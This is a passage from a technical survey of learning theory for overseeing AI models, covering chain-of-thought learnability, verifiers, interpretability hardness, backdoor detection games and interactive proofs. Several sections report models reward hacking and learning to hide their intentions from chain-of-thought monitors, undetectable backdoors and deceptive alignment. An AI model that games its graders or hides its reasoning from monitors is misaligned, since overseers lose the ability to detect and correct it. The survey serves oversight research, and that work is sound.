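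During training, the network is given the correct earlier steps, a practice called teacher forcing, but in use it has to rely on its own. Wies and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps. If each of 31 steps goes wrong once in 1,000 cases, the answer is wrong at most 3.1 per cent of the time. They also trained transformers the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model, to compute parities of half the input bits. At 32 bits, a transformer trained only on answers had learned nothing after two million updates, while one trained with the steps learned the task easily.

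Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, found that one gradient update can be enough. For each step, the gradient contains the step's label multiplied by each pair of earlier values, averaged over the examples. This product is 1 on every example for the right pair and averages nearly zero for a wrong pair. With somewhat more than d² examples of d bits, a single update points a one-layer transformer to all the right pairs. Training only has to find which signs to multiply, because a fixed layer in this transformer already computes the product of two signs.

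Teacher forcing matters because early mistakes otherwise ruin every later step. As an alternative, Kim and Suzuki run the network on additional unlabelled strings and switch off later steps while an earlier step still gives almost the same output for every string. The network then learns the steps one level at a time, in log₂ k updates for k secret bits, or five updates for 32 bits. In experiments with 32 secret bits out of 64 and 100,000 examples, training on answers alone made no progress. Training on step labels without teacher forcing or the switching method reduced the error on the steps but never led to a correct final answer. Networks trained with either method solved the task.

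Gaussian elimination would have solved this noiseless problem from about 70 examples, so the experiments show only a limit of gradient training. The more general result of Wies and colleagues also covers functions that, for cryptographic reasons, no efficient learner can learn from the answers alone. A small circuit of logic gates can compute any polynomial-time function, and each gate depends on only a few earlier values, so a network can learn the function efficiently if every gate's output is labelled. A developer who wants to keep such a function from an overseer therefore has to hide the steps too. Wies and colleagues leave open whether labelling a few steps would work as well as labelling all of them.

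### How much the working is worth

The text a language model writes before its answer is its chain of thought. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a model as a rule that reads a string and adds one symbol, repeated T times, with the last symbol as the answer. If the rule comes from a class with VC dimension V, about V log T examples are enough when the learner sees every symbol. When it sees only the answers, some classes need about VT. For V = 100 and T = 1,000, that is roughly 1,000 examples against 100,000, ignoring constant factors. Seeing every symbol helps this much because the same rule applies at every step, so a chain of thought with 1,000 steps contains 1,000 examples of it. If each step followed its own rule, the number of examples needed would grow in proportion to T even when the learner saw every symbol.

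The difference in computation can be greater. Suppose the rule writes a 1 whenever a weighted sum of the last d bits reaches a threshold. If the learner sees the working, each step gives a linear inequality that the weights must satisfy, and linear programming finds suitable weights in polynomial time. Joshi and colleagues prove that no efficient learner can work from answers alone unless constant-depth threshold circuits are efficiently learnable. Learning those circuits efficiently would contradict Kearns and Valiant's assumption about factoring, among other assumptions. The proof makes the repeated rule imitate a circuit, which requires many weights. For a circuit with 100 gates, 100 inputs and depth 4, the bound on the number of weights is about 20 billion. The theorem therefore gives little guidance about rules with only a few hundred weights.

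Joshi and colleagues also construct a class of rules that can imitate any program. The number of traces needed to learn a program depends mainly on its length and hardly at all on its running time. Researchers have since worked on exactly how many examples learning requires. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes an earlier result that removes the dependence on T but introduces a larger factor based on two kinds of VC dimension. Both that paper and *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) use a stricter standard, under which one wrong step makes the whole trace wrong.

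### Learning to check the steps

An overseer that cannot learn to produce good reasoning might still learn to recognise it. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that receives reasoning traces with the first faulty step, if there is one, marked. The learner picks any verifier from a known class that fits all the examples. The usual counting argument applies, so if the class contains a million verifiers, about 370 traces are enough for an error of 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence.

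This guarantee holds only for traces like those in the training data. A model that learns which step the verifier rejected can replace that step and try again. If the verifier wrongly accepts 1 in 100 faulty traces, there is a 95 per cent chance that it will accept at least one of 300 independent faulty attempts. The attempts may also become unlike the traces in the training data, and then the 1 in 100 error rate no longer holds.

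Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stricter goal. On most problems, the verifier must reject every faulty trace, however the model produced it. About log |H| training problems are still enough if each has only a few approved solutions, the training data includes all of them, and the number of possible steps is finite. The learner can then treat every departure from the approved solutions as an error, but the resulting verifier may also reject a correct proof that nobody approved.

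If a problem has many correct solutions and the learner sees only one, chosen at random, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to |H| itself, from hundreds to around a million in the example above. The learner then accepts a step only if every verifier that fits the data would accept it. Some classes avoid this growth, in particular those that contain, for any two of their verifiers, a verifier that accepts exactly what both accept.

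These results cover how many examples are needed, not how much computing time. Finding a verifier that fits the data may be as hard as the learning problems in earlier sections. Someone must also label the traces correctly, which is hard if the model reasons in ways the overseer can't follow.

### Whether the steps shown are the steps used

The theorems about labelled steps assume that the labels are the values actually used to compute the answer. A language model's answer need not depend on its chain of thought in this way. The networks that Tsilivis and colleagues trained with hints computed their parities without writing any steps.

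If the overseer can confirm every step in the model's working and the answer follows from those steps, the answer is right, even if the model reached it by another route. But to learn the model's function, or to predict what it will do on other inputs, the overseer needs the steps the model relies on.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues showed in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025) that a weaker model can get useful information from a stronger model's written reasoning. They used GPT-4o to monitor the stronger o3-mini on programming tasks for reward hacking, which means getting a good score through a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Monitoring was far more effective when GPT-4o could read o3-mini's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. But when they trained a model too hard against such a monitor, the model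 learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports a more direct test. Researchers added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where a model used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. A monitor that relied on the written steps would have missed the real reason for most of these answers.

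Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes Google's estimates of the effects in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of it in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

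In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty was the cause.

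## What access to the weights adds

An overseer that holds a model's weights can run the model on any input and can output the network itself as its rule, so it has nothing left to learn in the PAC sense. The theorems about functions that no efficient learner can find therefore don't apply to it directly. The overseer still lacks a usable form of the function, such as a rule short enough to read or a way to tell whether a particular answer is an exception.

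The weights sometimes reveal the set S of secret positions. In the sparse-parity experiments, the weights for those positions diverged from the others during training, so someone looking at them could identify S. A developer who wanted to hide S could try to rewrite the network so that it computes the same function but no weights stand out.

### Turning a network into a simpler rule

*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) defines PAC-distillation by analogy with PAC learning. The distiller gets random inputs from an unknown distribution and a complete description, such as a network's weights, of a function f from a source class. It must output a function from a target class, such as small decision trees, that meets the usual PAC standard of error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

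The distiller can always label the inputs by running f and then apply a learning algorithm, so distillation is never harder than learning. If the source and target classes are the same, the distiller can return f. The difficulty is in translating a function from one form into another.

Distillation can also need far fewer inputs. Suppose the classes are countable and a distiller with enough inputs can approximate every source function arbitrarily closely. Boix-Adserà proves that a number of inputs proportional to (1/ε) ln(1/δ) is then enough, however rich the classes are. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is about 46, ignoring constant factors, while the counting bound for learning 100-bit parities gave about 740. The distiller already has f, so it needs the inputs only to find which parts of the input space matter. This result assumes unlimited computing time. It also doesn't extend to cases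 where the target class contains no good match and the distiller only has to come close to the best available one. For some classes, no finite number of inputs is enough for that.

Sometimes the distiller only needs to run the network, without looking inside it. A k-junta is a function that depends on only k of its d input bits, so every k-sparse parity is one. Theorists conjecture that finding a k-junta from noisy random examples takes at least about d^k steps, or 10^12 for 6 bits out of 100. A distiller that can run the network can instead take two inputs with different outputs and repeatedly halve the set of bits on which they differ, finding a relevant bit after about seven runs. Finding all six bits and the rule that combines them takes a few hundred runs, ignoring constant factors.

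Decision trees are harder to extract this way. The search for large Fourier coefficients gives a way to predict a tree's answers, but it doesn't produce the tree. If the input distribution is arbitrary, finding a small tree is NP-hard for a distiller that can only run the network. For uniformly random inputs, the best method that Boix-Adserà cites takes slightly more than polynomial time.

Boix-Adserà reduces the running time to polynomial by using the network's internal values. Let φ(x) be the list of all hidden units' outputs on input x. Each path from the root of a tree corresponds to an AND of tests, such as "bit 3 is 1 and bit 17 is 0". The method assumes that for each AND, there is a vector w of length at most τ such that the weighted sum w·φ(x) equals 1 when the AND is true and 0 when it is false. This is a version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that trained networks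 encode important features of the input as linear functions of their internal values.

The algorithm builds paths one test at a time. It starts with the empty path, tries adding each possible test, and fits a linear probe, which is a regression on the hidden units' outputs, to find out whether the network represents the resulting AND. It extends only the paths that pass. There can't be many of them, because for uniformly random inputs at most

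2^(3k+4) × τ² × E[‖φ(x)‖²]

Probes of length τ or less can closely fit ANDs of k tests. A final step combines the surviving paths into the best tree. The procedure takes polynomial time for uniformly random inputs, but for other distributions the time also grows with 2^r, where r is the tree's depth. Learning such a tree from random examples should be much slower, since theorists conjecture that the time grows as d to a power proportional to r.

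To test the assumption, Boix-Adserà trained five-layer networks on random trees over 100 bits and ran a slightly modified version of the algorithm on the networks. For trees of depth 4, the algorithm probed about 94,000 of about 64 million possible ANDs, and the extracted trees matched all five originals on essentially every input. For depth 5, it probed about 540,000 of a possible 2.5 billion. Four of the five extracted trees matched on essentially every input, and the fifth was right on 97 per cent of inputs.

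These networks had learned small trees. Many networks compute functions that no small tree can match, and the method fails on those. An overseer can detect the failure by comparing the extracted tree with the network on fresh inputs, but would probably miss a disagreement on one input in a billion.

### Searching for circuits

Interpretability researchers often study one behaviour at a time instead of translating a whole network. They look for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that still produces the behaviour. In language models, they have found circuits for recalling facts and for identifying the indirect object of a sentence.

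Federico Adolfi and co-authors proved that many versions of this search are intractable in the worst case for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, even when an approximate answer is enough. Some less ambitious questions are tractable.

A network can encode any logical formula, outputting 1 when the formula is true and 0 otherwise. A circuit that always outputs 0 then matches the network on every input exactly when the formula has no solution, so confirming that a proposed circuit is right on every input is as hard as proving that a formula has no solution. Checking a circuit against a sample of inputs is quick, but finding one in a network with 1,000 units still means choosing among 2^1000 subsets of units.

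Heuristics may still work on the networks that training produces. However, *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that the circuits these heuristics find can be highly unstable. Replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can give a substantially different circuit, so an overseer may end up describing its examples instead of the model.

### Whether there is always an explanation

Even if circuits are hard to find, a short explanation of the network's behaviour might exist. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes a conjecture about this, starting from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

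The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which never map two different inputs to the same output. Here "circuit" means a list of logic gates, in this case with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of their outputs ends in n zeros with probability 2^(−n), and the probability that none does is

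(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 10, about a million inputs would each have to avoid an event with probability 1/1,024, and the chance that they all do is about 10^(−445). Some circuits have the property anyway, such as the circuit that flips every bit, where the reason is obvious.

According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time verifier that takes a circuit and some advice. For every circuit with the property, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept, but for 99 per cent of random circuits no advice does. The advice serves as an explanation, but it only has to be good evidence that the circuit has the property. If the verifier had to reject every circuit that lacked the property, then every logical formula with no solution would have a short proof of that fact, and NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt.

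The center chose a property that sampling can't easily detect. It first considered circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier could test for that with a few random inputs and no advice.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) write in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that if the conjecture is true, this is evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure in a network, which would make interpretability feasible. If it is false, they add, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect AI models to contain them. The Alignment Research Center writes that a refutation might lead it to change its research direction. A proof would be of limited use to an overseer, because the conjecture provides no way to find the advice, and the advice may make no sense to a person. A follow-up post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence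 conjecture*, proves that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones.

Random circuits differ greatly from neural networks, so Dunbar and Aaronson looked for random networks that are equally unpredictable. Using a standard approximation for wide networks, they show that different inputs give nearly independent outputs exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over Gaussian inputs. If two inputs have a correlation of k at one layer, their correlation at the next is a weighted average of 1, k, k², k³ and so on. The weight on 1 is proportional to the square of the activation function's average. For a nonlinear function, the correlation shrinks towards zero over many layers if that weight is zero, and otherwise settles at a positive value. Tanh meets both conditions, but ReLU does so only if it is shifted down by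 about 0.4.

Dunbar and Aaronson then state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The coincidence is that no input made up of +1s and −1s makes every output negative. As written, this is not rare. Each of the 2^n such inputs makes every output negative with probability 2^(−n), so a network has one input that does this on average, and if the inputs behave independently, about 37 per cent of networks have none. The verifier would have to accept all of those networks while accepting at most 1 per cent of random ones. Requiring only half of the outputs to be negative would fix this.

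The Alignment Research Center has since turned to a goal that is easier to test. Its *Competing with sampling* calls for algorithms that use a network's weights to estimate its average output, at least as accurately as one could by running it on random inputs for the same amount of time. Such algorithms would be most useful for rare failures. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is 10^(−18), so an overseer would need around 10^18 random runs to estimate it by sampling. An overseer that knew about the three conditions could estimate each one separately, with about three million runs in total.

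In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton reports that methods with access to a network's internals beat naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of multilayer perceptrons better than sampling does, but only on average over random weights. A trained network has structure that random weights lack, and someone has to find that structure before an algorithm can use it.

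### Detecting an altered input

An overseer may not need to explain the whole network just to tell whether one particular answer is an exception. The defender has this task in the detection game of Christiano and colleagues. It receives either the original function f with a random input or the altered function f* with the trigger, and must tell which. Let ε be the largest share of inputs on which f* may differ from f.

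The rules require the attacker to choose f before the trigger is drawn at random. Otherwise, the defender could do no better than a coin flip, even with unlimited computing power and a class whose VC dimension is only 1. Suppose inputs are uniformly random and each function in the class outputs 1 on a single n-bit string and 0 on all others. An attacker that saw the trigger first could choose f to output 1 on the trigger and f* to output 1 on another random string. Whether it received f or f*, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on a random string, along with an unrelated random input, so it could not tell which function it had.

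With the proper order and no limit on computing time, the result depends almost entirely on the VC dimension d. Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d·ε)),

where Θ stands for a quantity that matches d·ε up to constant factors. Their proof shows that the defender can guarantee at least 1 − 15dε and at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, as long as these are above one half. With d = 100 and ε = 0.00001, the best guarantee is between 98.5 and 99.95 per cent. If ε is above about 1 per cent, the attacker can hold any defender to a coin flip.

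To show that no defender can do better than the upper limit, Christiano and colleagues use d inputs that the class shatters. The attacker gives d − 1 of them probability ε each and the last one the rest, then labels the d − 1 rare inputs at random. If the trigger is a rare input, the attacker flips only that input's label. The defender can only guess, because a random labelling with one label flipped still looks like a random labelling.

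### Learning and voting

The defender achieves its guarantee by predicting the right answer for the suspect input from the function's values on random inputs. It uses a method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth that predicts the label of a new random input from m − 1 labelled examples, with error probability at most d/m.

If the function is f*, some of the examples may be altered, so the defender keeps each batch small. With m just above 1/(5ε), a batch has at most a one-in-five chance of containing an altered input. The defender repeats the prediction on many fresh batches and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer.

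If the function is f, a false alarm requires more than half of the predictions to be wrong, which has probability at most 2d/m. If it is f*, the vote can fail only if at least a quarter of the batches contain altered inputs, or if the method would fail on at least a quarter of them even with clean labels. With r batches, the first event has probability at most e^(−r/200), which is negligible for large r, and the second has probability at most 4d/m. Averaging over the two cases gives a failure probability of about 3d/m, which is less than 15dε.

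For d = 100 and ε = 0.00001, each batch has 20,000 examples, and 2,000 batches reduce e^(−r/200) to about 0.00005. The 4d/m bound requires a random trigger, because the method's error rate is an average over random inputs. An attacker that could choose the trigger would pick an input on which the method usually fails.

This prediction method takes exponential time. If the class has an efficient PAC learner, the defender can use that instead, which makes detection efficient too. About 920 votes are enough for a failure probability of 1 per cent. The learner needs a minimum number of examples in each batch, so ε has to be small enough that most batches contain no altered inputs.

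Christiano and colleagues also describe a defence that doesn't learn from examples. The defender draws one random function close to the one it was given and compares the two functions' answers on the suspect input. The guarantee is weaker by only a logarithmic factor, and they hope that approximate versions will need less computation.

### Detection without learning

The class Christiano and colleagues built to show that detection can be possible without learning works for a rather trivial reason. Its functions are so random that any two disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* to choose. They therefore add functions with one special-cased input, whose value is written into the function's description. This ensures that the attacker always has a valid f*, and the functions are still too random to learn. But the defender can read the description and check whether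 the suspect input is the special case.

Christiano and colleagues conjecture that such a class also exists without the shared random function, provided one-way functions exist. They also ask whether efficient detection is possible for Boolean formulas, another class that is hard to learn.

Decision trees are a more natural example. On uniformly random inputs, an overseer could learn the tree by asking questions and then use the voting defence, but Christiano and colleagues found a much faster check. The defender follows the suspect input down the tree once and raises an alarm if the path tests too many different bits.

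Suppose the trigger's path tests a different bits in the original tree and b in the altered one. At least a share 2^(−(a+b)) of all inputs follow both of these paths, and the two trees disagree on all of them. A valid alteration therefore requires

2^(−(a+b)) ≤ ε.

At least one of the two paths must be long, and it is probably the one in the altered tree. The original tree was fixed before the trigger was drawn at random, and a random input seldom reaches a deep leaf. In a tree with s leaves, the chance of reaching a leaf that receives at most a share δ/s of inputs is at most δ.

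For trees with up to 1,000 leaves and δ = 0.01, the defender raises an alarm at 17 or more different bits. With this threshold, it wins with probability at least 99 per cent, provided ε is below 10^(−10). The check needs no examples and takes about as long as evaluating the tree once. Voting needs many evaluations, because the defender has to label every example.

Christiano and colleagues call defences of this kind mechanistic, because they use the way the function computes its answer. The idea is not straightforward to extend to formulas. Flagging inputs that give some gate an unusual combination of values can fail. Thomas Read found a formula with a single altered input in which every gate receives each possible combination on at least an eighth of random inputs. The alteration is obvious in a shorter, equivalent version of the formula, so a defender might have to rewrite the formula before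 checking it.

### When reading cannot help

For circuits in general, the defender has no efficient strategy if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a circuit without changing what it computes. If two circuits of the same size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell which one was rewritten. Cryptographers showed in 2021 how to build an obfuscator that is secure under well-studied hardness assumptions.

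Under these assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable. The attacker can change the output on just one of the 2^n inputs, and no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when given the full description of the circuit and the trigger. The obstacle is a lack of computing time, as it is with learning, because the VC bound implies that a defender with unlimited computing time would almost always win.

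Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed that, under cryptographic assumptions, someone can alter a model in a way that no efficient inspection of it can detect. An overseer without access to the internals also faces limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under similar assumptions that filters outside a model cannot always recognise harmful prompts or outputs.

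### Whether training obfuscates

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like the circuits in their proof. Their attacker starts with a secret key and runs the finished circuit through an obfuscator, whereas gradient descent adjusts weights to reduce errors on data. They find it much more plausible that a trained model is obfuscated in the informal sense of being very hard to reverse-engineer.

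Linear probes could find the intermediate steps of the trees in Boix-Adserà's networks, and many other studies have found linear features in trained networks. But discovered circuits are unstable, which suggests that current methods often don't identify a network's structure reliably. The Alignment Research Center expects that a full explanation of a network could be as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people, so it wants algorithms, rather than people, to use the explanations.

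Christiano and colleagues study the detection game because of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well when it detects signs of training and badly otherwise. The trigger would then be an input without those signs, and it would not have been chosen at random. The voting defence is less reassuring here because it fits new functions to the model's usual behaviour, and a similar learning process may have produced the deception. A mechanistic check might carry over better to deceptive alignment if it could find the part of the network that detects signs of training.

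An overseer inside the company that trained the model could examine the training data and the saved versions of the network as well as the final weights. In the proof for general circuits, a defender with the attacker's original key could detect the trigger easily, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that records of training might help in a similar way.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to build its explanations of a model during training. *Competing with sampling* conjectures that for any training algorithm, a second algorithm can monitor it and produce an adequate explanation in about the same amount of time. If so, training and explaining a model would take roughly twice as much computation as training alone. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* attributes the plan to obfuscation, which in the worst case would make it hopeless to explain a model from its finished weights alone.

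The center also wants to train models against the resulting estimates of catastrophic behaviour. Training would favour any harmful structure that the estimator missed, much as the penalties on written reasoning favoured reward hacking that didn't appear in the reasoning. The estimator would have to withstand that pressure, and the center doesn't yet have a method for this. *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that the center doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem in identifying structure and feeding it into an estimator.

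## Verifying a learned rule with an untrusted prover

An overseer that can neither learn a rule nor interpret the weights can still ask a stronger system to argue that the rule is good, but it needs a way to check the argument without trusting the system. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff published the basic framework for this, the interactive proof, in 1985. A powerful prover makes a claim, a weak verifier asks it questions, and the verifier then accepts or rejects the claim.

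Suppose the prover claims that two graphs of 100 points each are different, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. The verifier can't try all the renamings, because there are about 10^158. Instead, it secretly flips a coin to choose one of the graphs, renames the points at random, and asks the prover which graph it started from. If the graphs are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the renamed graph gives the prover no information about the coin flip, so the prover is right half the time. Over 20 rounds, a prover making a false claim has about a one in a million chance of answering correctly every time.

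Shamir proved in 1992 that polynomial-time verifiers can check every claim in PSPACE through such exchanges, including the claim that a logical formula has no solution. However, the prover may need far more than polynomial time. Doubly efficient proofs avoid this difficulty by requiring that an honest prover also run in polynomial time.

### Proving that a rule is nearly the best

In the graph example, both parties can see the graphs, but a claim about a learned rule concerns a distribution of inputs, which the verifier can only sample. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) defined PAC verification for this case.

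Suppose a company trains a rule for an overseer, and the rule errs on 15 per cent of inputs. The overseer can roughly confirm that figure with a few hundred labelled examples. If it knew that another rule in the same class fits perfectly, it would reject this one. Usually it doesn't know, so 15 per cent could be the lowest error rate that any rule in the class achieves, or far above it. Agnostic learning is the task of finding a rule nearly as good as the best in a class when perhaps none of them fits perfectly.

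Let err(h) be the share of inputs on which rule h is wrong, and opt(C) the lowest error of any rule in the class C. The verifier wants a rule with

err(h) ≤ opt(C) + ε.

A PAC verification protocol must be complete and sound. Completeness means that when the prover is honest, the verifier has a probability of at least 1 − δ of accepting a rule that meets this standard. Soundness means that the verifier has a probability of at most δ of accepting a rule that misses the standard, whatever the prover does and however much computing power it has. Goldwasser and colleagues also require double efficiency.

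A proof that the company ran its training program correctly would not show that the learned rule is good. The program might have used skewed data, or it might have run as planned and still produced a poor rule.

### Borrowing the prover's queries

Goldwasser and colleagues give a protocol for functions with a few large Fourier coefficients, in which the prover can query the target function but the verifier gets only random examples. The target might be the result of an experiment that a developer can run on any input, while the overseer sees only the cases that happen to occur. (If the target were the model's own function, the overseer could simply question the model.)

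Without a prover, the verifier would have to solve the learning parity with noise (LPN) problem. Suppose the target follows a parity on 90 per cent of strings and the exceptions are scattered at random. The verifier almost never draws the same string twice, so its examples look like a parity with 10 per cent label noise. An efficient learner that came close to the best possible error from these examples alone would refute the assumption that LPN is hard.

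The problem becomes easy once someone names the parities with large coefficients. Each coefficient is an average over the data, so the verifier can estimate it from random examples. Including an extra parity does little harm, because its estimated coefficient will be close to zero, but a dishonest prover could leave out a parity that matters. The verifier therefore runs the search for large coefficients itself, relies on the prover only to answer queries, and hides examples with known labels among those queries.

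Suppose the strings have 100 bits and the threshold for a large coefficient is 0.1. In each round, the verifier takes 26 random labelled examples, picks one of the 100 bit positions at random, and flips that bit in all 26 strings. Adding the flipped strings together mod 2 in every combination gives about 67 million strings. The verifier describes these to the prover by sending a random set of 26 strings that generates them. It then asks for the target's value on all 67 million strings with bit 1 flipped, then with bit 2 flipped, and so on up to bit 100. Flipping the chosen bit a second time restores the original examples, so the prover's answers should include their labels, which the verifier already knows. The verifier rejects if any of these labels is wrong. Because the generating set is random, the prover can't tell which position the verifier chose or which strings it started from.

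The verifier then uses the answers to find parities. It guesses a parity's values on the 26 generating strings, which determine its values on all 67 million strings. For each bit position, it compares these values with the target's values on the same strings with that bit flipped. As in the earlier method with pairs of questions, a majority vote then shows whether the bit is in the secret set. The verifier tries all 67 million guesses, and for each parity with a large coefficient, one of them is right.

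If the prover lies in at most 2.5 per cent of the answers for each position, the votes are still right often enough for a round to find all the large coefficients at least half the time. If it lies more often for some position, the verifier has a 1 in 100 chance of having picked that position and, if it has, at least a 2.5 per cent chance of catching a lie using a known label. Each round therefore has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of catching the prover. In the proof, the verifier runs about 27,000 rounds to keep the chance of error to 1 per cent.

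In total, the verifier uses about 690,000 labelled examples for the search and has to process the prover's answers to about 1.8 × 10^14 questions. The protocol therefore helps an overseer that cannot query the target, provided it has enough computing time.

Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, reduced the number of examples needed so that it no longer depends on the length of the strings. Their verifier sorts all parities at random into groups instead of searching for individual ones. There are few enough groups to handle, but enough that no group is likely to contain two parities with large coefficients. The verifier then estimates the largest coefficient in each group from the sum of the fourth powers of that group's coefficients.

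Fourth powers work because they suppress small coefficients. Suppose a group contains one coefficient of 0.3 and many below 0.01. The sum of squares could be anything from 0.09 to 1, depending on how many small ones there are. The fourth powers add up to between 0.0081 and 0.0082, and the fourth root of either number is about 0.3. The verifier can therefore estimate the largest coefficient in each group, and the prover has to name a parity whose coefficient matches that estimate.

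This verifier also needs answers to queries, and it gets them from the prover. It prepares its Q queries in advance and inserts, at a random position, one example whose answer it already knows. Each query on its own looks uniformly random, so the prover can't recognise the known example. A single false answer has a 1 in Q chance of falling on that example. The verifier repeats the test about Q times, which takes on the order of Q² examples in all.

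Gur and colleagues use the same approach for two other classes on uniformly random inputs. The first is k-juntas, functions that depend on at most k of the input bits. The prover does the computationally intensive search for the relevant bits, and the verifier needs about 2^k examples, times a factor that depends on k and the accuracy but not on the number of irrelevant bits. The second is constant-depth circuits with AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates. The verifier takes quasi-polynomial time and gets a rule whose error may exceed the best possible by a factor that grows slowly with n. In 2024, learning these circuits from random examples without a prover was a long-standing open problem, even when a circuit in the class fits the data perfectly.

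### How many examples a prover saves

In other protocols both parties have only random examples, and the verifier needs fewer of them. Goldwasser and colleagues start with threshold rules on the numbers from 0 to 1, which answer 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it. Suppose 12 per cent of the data are inputs below 0.4 with label 1, and another 12 per cent are inputs above 0.6 with label 0. A cut-off below 0.4 gets the whole second group wrong, and any other cut-off gets the whole first group wrong. So every threshold rule has an error of at least 12 per cent. The prover can send 0.4 and 0.6 as a certificate, and the verifier can check the two percentages with a fixed number of examples.

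For a single threshold, this saves no examples, because learning the threshold takes just as few. It does save examples when a rule consists of d thresholds side by side and the prover sends d certificates. The verifier then needs only about √d examples, because it tests whether the overall pattern of errors matches the prover's description instead of checking each certificate separately.

The table compares the number of examples for a fixed accuracy when the input distribution is unknown, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

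| Class | To learn | To verify |
|---|---|---|
| d thresholds side by side | d | √d, if the verifier accepts up to twice the best error |
| Unions of d intervals | d | √d |
| Any class of VC dimension d | d | At least √d |
| A certain class of random rules | d | At least d, if the accepted rule must belong to the class |

*PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2026) gives the results for intervals and for arbitrary classes. To see why the verifier needs √d examples, take d inputs that the class shatters. In one case, every label is a fresh coin flip, and no rule does better than chance. In the other, each input gets one label slightly more often than the other, and the best rule does slightly better than chance. A dishonest prover can describe the second case as the first. A single label from an input looks the same in both cases, so the verifier gets evidence only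 when it draws the same input more than once, which takes about √d draws, as in the birthday paradox.

In the last row, each rule in the class answers 0 on a random half of about d² inputs, while the correct label is always 1. The best rule is the one that answers 0 on the least likely inputs. To compare the rules, the verifier has to find out which inputs are likely, and the prover can't do that work for it.

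The verifier can need far fewer examples than a learner, but the prover may need far more. With 10,000 intervals and ε = 0.1, the bounds are about 32,000 examples for the verifier and about two million for learning. The bound for an honest prover is about 10^12 examples, because the prover has to describe the data accurately enough to pass the verifier's test.

If the honest prover has unlimited time, the verifier needs only about 1/ε labelled examples for any class of rules, as long as each input has one fixed label. In the protocol by Gur and colleagues, the prover searches the whole class for the best rule and then proves that it did so correctly. The verifier may still need many unlabelled inputs, as it does for the class of random rules. An overseer could use this protocol only if some system could carry out the search, and a system that could search the class of all small circuits could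 also break pseudorandom functions.

### Checking a particular algorithm's result

Developers rarely have proof that a neural network they trained is close to the best network of its size. Mutreja and Shafer therefore use a lower standard, which requires the rule only to be about as good as what a named algorithm would produce on average. Their protocol applies to algorithms that use statistical queries, which are requests for averages over the data. The verifier runs the algorithm, gets the averages from the prover, and tests them on its own examples. If the queries in each batch sort the data into s cells, testing the answers takes on the order of √s examples, whereas computing them can take on the order of s.

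The verifier saves more examples when the algorithm makes a long series of queries, each depending on earlier answers. If the prover answers them all from the same data set, later queries can pick up accidental features of that data set. With the best methods, the number of examples needed to answer k such queries grows roughly as √k. But a verifier that receives the finished list of queries and answers can test them all on fresh examples, and the number it needs grows only as log k. For a million queries with a tolerance of 0.01, about 96,000 fresh examples are enough to check the answers with 99 per cent confidence, while producing the answers takes roughly 10 million, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

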